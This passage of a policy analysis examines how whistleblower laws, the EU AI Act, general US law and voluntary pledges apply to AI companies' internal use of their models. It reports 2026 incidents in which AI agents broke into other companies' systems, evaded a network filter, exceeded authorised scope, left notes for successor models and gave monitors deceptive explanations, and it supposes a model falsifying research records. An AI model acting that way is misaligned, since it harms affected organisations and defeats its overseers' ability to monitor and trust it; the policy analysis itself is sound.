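The omission matters less than it seems. New York's general whistleblower law already protects contractors and covers reports of dangers even when no law has been broken. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a threat of significant harm to one person can be enough to qualify, so the engineer would be better protected in New York than in California. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has also covered reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety since January 2025, so employees there don't depend on SB 315 for this protection. But OpenAI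 and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and most of their staff there would have to rely on California's narrower rules.

New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, has invited people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file complaints through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. She can already act on some of these complaints under data-security and anti-hacking laws. California's law doesn't require its Attorney General to keep such reports confidential.

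The EU AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of violations of the Act. The directive protects employees, contractors and whistleblowers' relatives. It also protects some public disclosures, for example when danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act. The AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

The European protection has the same uncertain scope as the Act. A company could argue that a report about a model it never meant to release doesn't concern a violation, though an employee with reasonable grounds to think it does should still be protected. Member states implement the directive through national law, so an engineer in San Francisco could write to the AI Office but probably couldn't use European law to contest a dismissal.

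### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Congress in May 2025, with co-sponsors from both parties. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider it the strongest proposal so far, mainly because it covers a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Whistleblowers would be protected if they reasonably believed that a model posed such a danger, without having to show that the danger was illegal or estimate whether it could kill more than 50 people.

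Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate voted 50–46 in July to start debate on the defence bill, too few votes to proceed, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that the defence bill was still unresolved in mid-November.

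If neither bill passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think it is still unclear what they will do about AI. Whistleblower protection also has industry support, since Anthropic included it in a draft federal bill described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

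### What insiders have revealed since 2024

In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left the company and refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise it. According to Sayidali and colleagues, he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them silent and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to protect people who went public after other channels had failed.

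SB 53 provides for an anonymous channel to the board and protects some warnings about lawful conduct. It does not protect employees who go public, so it would not have given Kokotajlo what he wanted.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove, but only for employees whose reports it protects. Concerns about child safety would rarely meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

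These cases show that AI companies can make it risky for insiders to speak out. They are weaker evidence that insiders reveal breaches of duty when companies use AI internally, because the 2024 letter described no particular breach and the executive had objected to a customer product. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" in a September letter to the Senate, but did not describe them. Employees may also have made confidential reports to the authorities.

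The main incidents of 2026 mostly became known in other ways.

| Incident | Who made it public |
|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face, before OpenAI identified its own agents |
| Benchmark result posted on GitHub | OpenAI, though the model's post was already public |
| Claude models' breaches of three organisations | Anthropic |
| Further incidents allegedly involving OpenAI agents | Outside researchers, according to CNA |
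| Notes that an internal OpenAI model left, apparently for later versions | Reuters |
| Internal models that gave monitors deceptive explanations | Axios, from unnamed sources |

No whistleblower is publicly known to have revealed any of the first four events, each of which involved systems outside the company. The last two took place inside the company, where outsiders could not see them, so journalists probably needed help from people with inside knowledge. This supports the critics' claim that purely internal events come to light only through insiders. But if those people were employees, they went to the press, and SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press.

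### How far insiders can be relied on

Kwon and Casper argue that a whistleblower must recognise a problem, understand its legal significance and accept a risk to their career. The engineer could fail at the first step if the model's false records were convincing enough. Even an employee with a correct suspicion may struggle to connect it to a legal duty, because they may not know whether the law covers their employer. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI as a publicly known large frontier developer. The career risk can also extend to the whistleblower's family, since in the San Francisco area both partners often work in AI, and California's law doesn't protect relatives.

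Whistleblowing also depends on how many people see the work. Suppose that 400 employees could notice a serious breach and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^400, or about 98%. If AI systems take over most of the research and only 20 people still watch it, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

These numbers are invented, and real decisions wouldn't be independent, because colleagues share an employer and often own its shares. But automation could weaken whistleblowing in this way even if nobody became less honest or brave. Tighter security could have the same effect, since a company that protects its best model from theft will let fewer people near it. The danger is greatest if an executive and a few trusted researchers seize power, because everyone who knows is taking part. Companies haven't reached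 that point, and people still supervise the work that Anthropic's models lead.

Defenders reply that whistleblowing is meant to be a backstop. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, cite research showing that companies improve their internal reporting when regulators take whistleblower protection seriously. They argue that employees will have less need to go outside the company if the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services implement SB 53 well. A small number of reports could therefore mean either that the law works or that employees are afraid to use it.

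Other industries rely on whistleblowers too. In finance, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Enron's accounting fraud and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis, and both protect people who report wrongdoing. In aviation, whistleblowers have led to significant safety improvements, according to Townhall's *Let Whistleblowers Whistle* (2026), though it gives no examples.

But in both fields, whistleblowers add to what officials already learn. Independent auditors check the accounts of listed companies, and government inspectors examine banks and airlines. By contrast, California has an adviser who reads summaries he cannot verify. The comparison is a good argument for protecting AI whistleblowers, but not for relying on them alone. Similarly, the September letter to the Senate included binding standards and mandatory independent audits among its minimum demands, and listed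 whistleblower protection among the further measures that deserved attention.

The Securities and Exchange Commission also pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, whereas Grassley's bill offers no reward. A similar reward under SB 53 would not help much unless the penalties rose too, because 30% of the act's maximum penalty for one violation is $300,000, about a sixth of what Kokotajlo put at risk.

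Aviation may offer a better model for cases like the engineer's. Pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA, which cannot punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots and controllers report promptly. With a similar system for AI, the engineer could have reported the false records without having to decide whether his employer had broken the law.

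## The reply that existing rules already cover internal deployment

Better protection for insiders would matter less if existing law already governed how companies use their internal models. The European Commission thinks EU law largely does. In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems that get out of control. She added that EU rules cover a model's whole lifecycle, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports.

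The American state laws explicitly mention internal use, so the dispute is over how much they require. The EU AI Act doesn't mention it, so defenders of the reply must first show that the Act applies. They can add that laws on securities, personal data, consumer protection, hacking and negligence bind AI companies like any others. They can also point out that in 2026 developers withdrew a model and paused training without any legal order.

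### Four routes into the AI Act

Pistillo finds four ways to read the Act's scope as including internal deployment. All of them concern AI systems rather than models alone.

The simplest argument relies on the phrase "for own use in the Union" in the EU AI Act's definition of putting into service. A developer that gives researchers in its Paris office an internal coding system has arguably put that system into service. This would include an American company, because the Act covers providers wherever they are based. The Act's definition of an AI system doesn't depend on whether staff or customers use it.

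On a bolder reading, internal use counts as placing on the market. The Act requires a supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and Pistillo argues that this need not be a sale. The Commission's guide to product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and another EU regulation includes goods a company uses in its own business. But Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the natural meaning of "placing on the market", and it would leave little difference between the Act's two terms.

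The Act also applies to deployers located in the Union, so it would cover the Paris office as a user even if colleagues in California built the system. Finally, the Act covers foreign providers and deployers when someone uses their system's output in the Union. A company that runs the system only in California could still come under the Act if its researchers in Paris use the results.

These arguments are fairly good, but they are weaker for automated research than they seem. The Act's heaviest duties on AI systems apply to high-risk uses, and the EU has postponed those rules to 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A system that writes training code would not normally be high-risk. The critics care most about duties such as reducing systemic risk and reporting serious incidents. These fall on providers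 of general-purpose models, and the Act covers those models only when a provider places them on the market.

### From the system to the model

Pistillo connects the two through Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market under the recital. This would cover most automated research, because a model needs tools, permissions and access to code before it can run experiments.

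If this is right, the model in the earlier example would be on the market in April, when engineers begin using it, not in September. A company that had signed the Code of Practice would then have to submit its first Model Report in April too. That would answer much of the complaint that European regulators learn about a model too late.

But the recital then excludes a provider's use of its own model for "purely internal processes", as long as these aren't essential to a product or service for third parties and don't affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this sentence in a footnote and builds his argument on the one before it. The quoted sentence is the most serious obstacle to his argument in the text, since it directly addresses a company's use of its own model.

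The Commission's guidelines show how the exclusion might work in practice by listing examples of placing a general-purpose model on the market. Pistillo cites one as a model "used for internal processes", which sounds as if any internal use would count. The fuller wording in Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* requires the processes to be essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or to affect the rights of people in the EU. Even with that condition, the example is probably the best evidence for the reply, because the Commission accepts that some purely internal use counts as market placement. The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm Freshfields notes, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

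Coverage then depends largely on the meaning of "essential". A company could argue that its researchers would build the next model anyway, only more slowly, and that a model still in development isn't yet a product. The Commission could answer that an AI company can't keep providing its service without new models. A company whose models write most of its code, as Anthropic's do, would have trouble calling its internal model inessential. By this argument, the case for coverage gets stronger as a company automates more of its work. The argument would not apply to a laboratory that sells nothing and plans to sell nothing, however much of its research it had automated.

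A recital also has limited legal force. Pistillo cites EU court decisions under which a recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it. He uses these decisions against a recital that seems to widen the research exemption, but they could also apply to the sentence he relies on. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they are placed on the market. A court that gave priority to that definition could find that an internal research model isn't a general-purpose model under the Act.

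Pistillo replies that the Act would then, oddly, cover a company's internal systems when they ran on narrow, less capable models but not when they ran on its most powerful ones. This is a reasonable argument about the law's purpose, but the legislators may have intended to regulate powerful models mainly once they reach the market. The exclusion in Recital 97 suggests that they considered internal use and meant to exempt some of it.

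### Research exceptions

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Kwon and Casper think this can't cover research aimed at commercial models. Pistillo argues more fully that a general-purpose model has many purposes, so nobody developed it specifically for science. A recital also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which falls under the Act once a system is in service.

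To separate scientific research from product research, Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH defines scientific research as work done in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes improving a production process. By this distinction, training a small model to deceive in order to study deception would be scientific research, and finding ways to use chips more efficiently in the next training run would be product research.

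The analogy helps in extreme cases. But the Large Hadron Collider is both enormous and plainly scientific, and EU data-protection law counts applied and privately funded research as scientific whatever its size. An internal model might also discover a learning method that the company publishes and then uses in its next product. Pistillo leaves another case open, in which a company puts a general-purpose model into a system built only for science. The exemption refers to "AI systems or AI models", so the company might claim it for the system alone.

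Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo reads this as the period before any deployment, including internal. The exemption would then cover the engineers' work on the model in March but not the model's own work on its successor from April. A company could answer that it is still developing the model in April because it is still changing it.

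Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memorandum, says the Act sets a "clear-cut rule" covering internal systems. It also says, more accurately, that the Act's application to internal deployment "remains an open question".

### What European officials have said

The idea that the rules cover a model's lifecycle comes from the same guidelines. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission considers the lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run and include all later development, deployment and use. One common kind of internal model is a version without safeguards that a company gives its staff. If that version comes from the same pre-training run as a model the company sells in the EU, it is plausibly part of the covered model's lifecycle, and the company would have to manage the risks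 of both.

But the lifecycle determines how long the duties last once the Act covers a model. It doesn't bring a model under the Act if the company never places any version on the market. Virkkunen's answer therefore works for internal versions of commercial models but leaves the critics' main case unresolved.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases. She begins with OpenAI's finding that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. She thinks the question is especially important for recursive self-improvement, which would often happen through internal deployment. The Commission could make many arguments for covering in-house models, so she is right to warn that companies can't assume these models are out of scope. This is a weaker claim than saying that the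 law already covers them.

The Commission has been more definite about models that escape during a test. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and gave Hugging Face as an example. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the Act's coverage of such models as an open question. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relays the Euronews report, experts think the Act doesn't apply because it generally exempts testing before market entry.

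The official's position would let the Commission respond to the attacks of 2026, but it is hard to derive from the Act's text. Placing a model on the market means supplying it, and OpenAI didn't supply its agents to Hugging Face. The Act does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that the test became a real-world test when the agents reached another company's systems. But under the Act, a provider plans real-world testing and follows rules on consent, which doesn't fit a case where agents escaped.

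Even if courts accepted the official's view, it would make a poor rule for prevention, because a company would have to report an escape after it happened but would not have to assess the risk beforehand. The rule would also never apply to a model that stayed inside the company and quietly distorted its research.

### The same model in Paris and in California

Suppose the developer in the earlier example has 40 researchers in Paris. From April they use the unreleased model to write training code for its successor, which the company plans to sell in the EU. The company has put an AI system into service for its own use in the Union, and under Recital 97 the model inside it counts as placed on the market. The exclusion for internal processes probably does not apply if the work is essential to the company's next product. The scientific exemption does not apply either, because the research is commercial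 and the model was built for general use. The Commission would have the better argument, but a court could still disagree about what is essential or decide that the model was still in development.

If the company abandoned its plans to sell anything, the exclusion for purely internal processes would become a much stronger defence, even though its researchers would be doing the same work.

Now suppose that only staff in California use the model, so the company has neither a user nor any use of its own in the Union. If it sends the results to Paris and researchers there use them, the rule on outputs could cover the system. It is less clear that the duties on general-purpose models would apply, because the company has not put the system into service in the Union.

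If nothing goes to Paris, the Commission could still argue that the successor contains code the internal model wrote, so European customers are using the model's output. A court would probably reject that argument, because it would bring the maker of almost any foreign product made with AI under the Act. The Act would cover the successor when it went on sale, but by then the internal model would already have written the code.

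| How the company uses the internal model | Best argument that the Act applies | Strength of the case for the model duties |
|---|---|---|
| As a staff version of a model on sale in the EU | The duties last for the whole lifecycle | Good |
| In Paris, to build a product for sale | Own use in the Union that is essential to a product | Fair, but untested |
| In Paris, with no product planned | Own use in the Union | Weak |
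| In California, with results used in Paris | Output used in the Union | Weak |
| In California, with nothing sent to the EU | The successor contains the model's output | Very weak |

A company could therefore reduce its exposure to the Act by denying its European staff access to its newest model. A company with most of its researchers in San Francisco would lose little by doing this.

### What general law would require after an incident

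American companies also have to follow laws that aren't specific to AI. Suppose that in June the model leaves the developer's network, breaks into a medical supplier's server and copies patient records.

A publicly traded developer must disclose the incident if it considers it material to investors, but a privately held developer has no such duty. State breach-notification laws, and perhaps federal health-privacy rules, would require notice to the patients, but the notice would normally come from the supplier that held their records. The supplier and the patients might never learn which model was responsible.

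CNA explains that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act if the developer had concealed a known danger or made false claims about its safeguards. Federal prosecutors could use fraud and hacking statutes and argue that the company knowingly or recklessly allowed the intrusion, but intent could be hard to prove, as in the Hugging Face case.

The supplier and the patients could also sue for negligence under tort law. They would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their loss. American courts often limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, which could be a problem for a supplier whose main cost was repairing its systems. A lawsuit could still be informative, because plaintiffs can demand internal records that no regulator in California can. The developer's own safety framework might help them show what reasonable care required.

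Suppose instead that the model falsifies an experiment's results and steers its successor's training in the wrong direction. A researcher discovers this before anyone outside the company is hurt.

| Law | After the theft of patient records | After the falsified experiment | Before internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities disclosure | A public company must disclose a material incident | Probably nothing | No duty to assess the model |
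| Breach notification | Notice to the patients, normally from the supplier | Nothing | Nothing |
| Consumer protection | Possible FTC action over deception or unfair practices | Possible action if the company misleads consumers about safety | No required test or report |
| Computer-crime law | Possible prosecution | Probably nothing | A ban on intrusion, but no required safeguards |
| Negligence | Possible compensation | Nothing without harm to someone | A reason to take care, but no required test or report |

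The falsified experiment is much closer to what the critics fear from automated research, but general law hardly applies to it because nobody outside the company has been hurt yet.

General law has some effect before harm occurs. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, and the FTC can act against unfair practices that are likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. The incentive to prevent damage is strongest for harms that a victim could notice and trace to the company. It is weak for a slow corruption of research, or for a catastrophe so large that the company couldn't pay the damages. None of these laws requires a company to disclose that it has started using a new model internally.

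### Withdrawals, pauses and promises

Defenders of voluntary practice can point to a better record than they could a year earlier. OpenAI took its long-running model away from staff after the GitHub incident, though no law required it to, as Transformer notes. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon thought it was a good sign for safety that the company had given up a popular system "at expense to internal acceleration". This is a fair point, because the decision slowed the company's own research.

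Anthropic also did more than the law clearly required. After the Hugging Face attack, it reviewed over 140,000 of its evaluation runs and found the three break-ins by Claude models, according to Hardwareluxx. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

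OpenAI's pauses went further. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference with tool-use would include a model editing code or launching experiments for staff, so on its plain wording the September pause covered the internal deployment that the critics want the law to regulate.

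These cases show that a company can stop using a model internally when it wants to, which weakens the argument that any rule on internal deployment would be unworkable, but they don't show that companies will stop in time. OpenAI acted after a model had misbehaved, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI decides when that is, and outsiders can't easily check whether a pause is complete. A decision not to release a model is a weaker safeguard than a pause, because it does not stop staff from using the model. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

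The White House accord of 29 September adds little that anyone can enforce. The Associated Press and NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These controls and audits could cover a company's use of its own models. But the accord is voluntary, and by calling it "morally binding" Trump conceded that no court will enforce it.

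In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which shows that a company can abandon a voluntary commitment. The decision was a rational response to competition, since a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival overtake it. For the same reason, voluntary pledges are least reliable when several companies are nearly level and each fears falling behind.

Anthropic still paused some of its training that summer, so a company may act responsibly after withdrawing a promise to do so. But its rivals and the public can't rely on it doing so. A public promise can gain some legal force, because California can penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework and the FTC can pursue misleading claims.

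### Coverage, adequacy and enforcement

The claim that existing rules "already cover" internal deployment can mean that the rules apply to it, that the duties they impose are adequate, or that someone can enforce those duties. A defender of the claim may prove one of these and still be wrong about the others.

| Rules | Is internal use within scope? | Are the duties adequate? | Can anyone enforce them? |
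|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Sometimes, and the limits are disputed | Broad duties, but the company judges whether the risk is acceptable | Yes, if the Commission knows about the model and the Act applies |
| US state laws | Yes | Mostly descriptions and summaries | Partly, with few means of checking |
| General law | Mainly when it causes harm | Little is required beforehand | Yes, but usually after the harm |
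| Voluntary commitments | If the company chooses | They vary and can change | Only where another law makes a promise binding |

In the EU, whether existing rules are adequate depends heavily on what the companies themselves report. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Future Society and other groups say that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. These critics support the Act and want the Commission to enforce it fully.

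Enforcement has begun, but it hasn't yet settled anything about internal deployment. In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The safety questions covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor models after release. On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Office wants to know how many there were, which of them happened in Europe and which models were involved.

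A complete answer from OpenAI would have to include the internal model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so the Commission is at least trying to get information about an unreleased model. If OpenAI refused, arguing that the Act doesn't cover that model, a court might have to decide the question that Pistillo and Andrš leave open. If OpenAI answers voluntarily, the Commission will learn more, but the law will stay unclear.

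Virkkunen also gave the best evidence against her own claim that the EU's tools are sufficient. She told ECO and other journalists that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, that it had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Officials had said in July that both companies briefed them before the first incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both accounts can be true, but together they suggest that the Commission depends mostly on what companies notice and choose to report.

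The Commission's position has improved since May, when The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that four or five meetings with Anthropic had not produced access to the company's Mythos model. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission can now demand access to covered models and is building secure facilities to test them itself. It can also require a company to reduce a model's risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

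Most of these remedies were designed for products. Recalling a model from the European market has no effect if only engineers in San Francisco use it. The Commission would instead have to order safeguards or impose fines, and its practical power would come largely from the company's wish to keep selling other models in Europe. The Commission would have less power over a company that used all its models only internally.

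## The objection from trade secrets and research freedom

The other main reply to the critics is that internal use is too sensitive to regulate closely. Companies and their allies fear that regulation would expose trade secrets, produce reports that help spies, compel speech, and slow research or drive it elsewhere. California's legislature heard several of these objections in 2025 and made internal-use reports confidential before passing SB 53.

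### How California's reports became confidential

In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, announced a version that would have made more information public. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, describes a duty to publish safety protocols and risk evaluations "in redacted form to protect intellectual property". According to Transformer, an earlier version of the bill would also have made the reports on internal use public.

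By 5 September, recent amendments had removed risk assessments of internally used models from the bill's public disclosure requirements, according to the California Legislature's staff analysis, *SB 53*. Developers would instead send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. The amendments also dropped a requirement that developers undergo independent audits starting in 2030.

Transformer attributes the switch to fierce opposition from companies and the negotiations that followed. Neither it nor the staff analysis names a company that asked for this amendment. California State Assembly staff listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet said they would oppose it unless the legislature amended it further. Anthropic supported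 the bill and wrote approvingly of the confidential summaries in its letter. The industry was divided, but pressure from companies is still the best available explanation for the change.

The three associations objected to the summaries despite their confidentiality. In a joint letter about the September version, they called reporting every three months unnecessary and warned that the state would have to protect the summaries from criminals and foreign adversaries, but the legislature kept the summaries.

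Protecting trade secrets is a much better reason to keep the assessments confidential than to drop the audits, because an auditor bound to secrecy could have checked a company's claims without publishing anything. After both amendments, the public could no longer read the assessments and no independent auditor would check them.

### What a public report would give away

California law treats information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has tried to keep it secret. A report on internal use could reveal such information even if it left out how the company trained the model. Suppose a developer reported in June that 300 engineers were using a new model that could run two-day experiments without help. Competitors would learn roughly how far ahead the developer was and when to expect its next product. Kwon and Casper, who want more oversight, accept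 that companies have legitimate secrets in their models, development methods and evaluations.

According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must justify what they remove. The three associations wanted the law not to require disclosure of such information at all, which would have spared companies from justifying each redaction. But readers would then have had no way to tell whether a company had left out a protected secret or an embarrassing result.

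The internal-use summaries have stronger protection because the California Legislature exempted them from the Public Records Act, which lets the public request state documents. According to PolicyRisk's *SB 53*, officials must also weigh the risks to trade secrets and security before they share reports under SB 53 with other parts of government.

Oregon has tested a similar arrangement with drug companies. Its 2018 law requires manufacturers to report the reasons for large price increases. The state publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Oregon and California, described the results in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). By May 2020 manufacturers had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports. The industry put the total at over 10,500 by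 December 2023, and Oregon had not published any of them.

This is good evidence that a state agency can refrain from publishing what companies tell it. It also suggests that companies claim secrecy very often when doing so is easy, though the figures don't show how many of the claims in Oregon were justified.

Companies can also argue that forced disclosure takes their property. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and the Supreme Court has recognised that trade secrets can be property. Much depends on whether the owner, when developing the information, could reasonably expect it to stay secret. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes SB 53's redaction rules and limits on publication as a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of such claims.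 The argument is especially weak against the internal-use summaries, because a secret that a company shares in confidence with a few officials usually keeps its value unless it leaks.

### A file worth stealing

The associations' security objection is harder to answer than their trade-secret objection, because a spy could steal the developers' summaries even if the state never published them. The associations wrote that without "ironclad safeguards" the bill's transparency requirements could "unintentionally make us less safe". One office would hold summaries from every large developer. If a summary showed that a company's monitoring often missed a certain kind of sabotage, a spy could use it to decide which company to attack, and how.

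The associations quoted the expert group that Governor Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047, claiming it had warned against this level of disclosure. In the passage they quoted, the group only recommended care with details of concrete vulnerabilities, and said that companies can publish general details about risks without undermining security. That advice supports a report that describes risks without describing methods. For example, a company could disclose that its model got past a monitor in 3 of 200 trials without explaining how.

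SB 53's summaries can be so general that a spy might gain little from stealing one. Theft becomes more dangerous as reports become more useful to officials. A regulator who wants to question a company's safety case needs to know which attacks its safeguards failed to stop, and a foreign intelligence service would want the same information. Critics who ask for underlying test results also have to explain where the state would keep them.

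According to the California Legislature, the Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that the Office of Emergency Services might need low millions of dollars a year for its work under the act, plus possibly significant one-time costs for staff time and computer systems. That budget has to cover reviewing incidents and writing annual reports as well as security, and it is small compared with what a hostile government could spend on breaking in.

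Better-funded regulators have failed to keep confidential information secure. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, told Congress that intruders had broken into its email system and accessed sensitive information about banks' financial condition.

However, the most valuable things to steal, the model's weights and the company's research code, stay on the company's own computers. Kwon and Casper argue that competition discourages developers from protecting them enough. Isolating a research cluster from the internet, restricting who can use a model and vetting suppliers all cost money and slow the company down. A rule that made companies improve their security could prevent more theft than confidential reports would cause. This is a reason to check companies' security, but regulators would still have to handle the reports carefully.

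The state could reduce the danger by leaving sensitive evidence at the company. An official could read detailed test results there and send the state only a conclusion and a record of the material examined. A thief who broke into the state's computers would then find much less. But the state would have to pay for more visits by people with technical skill, and it would depend on the company to preserve the evidence.

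### Compelled speech

A company can also object that a report forces it to speak. The First Amendment protects a right not to speak as well as a right to speak, and it applies to businesses. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that the outcome often turns on which of three tests a court applies:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state must have a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored law. Few laws pass.
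- Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- Under the most lenient test, named after the Supreme Court's *Zauderer* case, the state can require factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures if they are reasonably related to its purpose and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass.

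Courts have recently become less willing to apply the lenient test. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that required platforms to report on their content moderation, including on topics such as hate speech and misinformation. The court ruled for the owner of the social network X, which had challenged the law.

A case from the same year, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, is closer to internal use. California had required online services to assess the risks their products posed to children and report on them to the state in confidence. The state argued that a confidential report couldn't be unconstitutional compelled speech. The court disagreed and again applied strict scrutiny because, as Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, the law made businesses "opine on" the risk of harmful content. Confidentiality is therefore a good answer to the fear of losing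 trade secrets, but it doesn't fully resolve the First Amendment objection.

The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in the Oregon drug case. It distinguished reports to a government agency from messages that a company must give directly to the public. It noted that many agencies, including tax authorities and chemical regulators, rely on compulsory reports, and found compelling reasons not to presume that such reports need strict scrutiny. It upheld Oregon's law as a regulation of commercial speech because the reports concerned drugs that people could buy.

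Lawyers disagree about how far this ruling reaches. Part of the Appeal, a legal newsletter, interprets it as reserving strict scrutiny for reports that require a company to state a political or ideological message. PhRMA (2026), the drug industry's association, told the Supreme Court that the ruling sets an intermediate standard for "product-specific" information. The difference matters for internal deployment because a model that only staff use is not yet a product. California could probably require internal-use summaries under a fairly lenient test if the newsletter is right, but if PhRMA is right, the state would first have to connect an unreleased model to something the company sells.

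| Case | What the law required | Who received it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) | Reports on content moderation | The state, for publication | Blocked |
| *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) | Reports on risks to children | The state, in confidence | Blocked |
| *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025) | Reasons for drug price increases | The state, which publishes most of it | Upheld |
| *xAI v. Bonta* (March 2026) | Summary of training data | The public | In force while the case continues |

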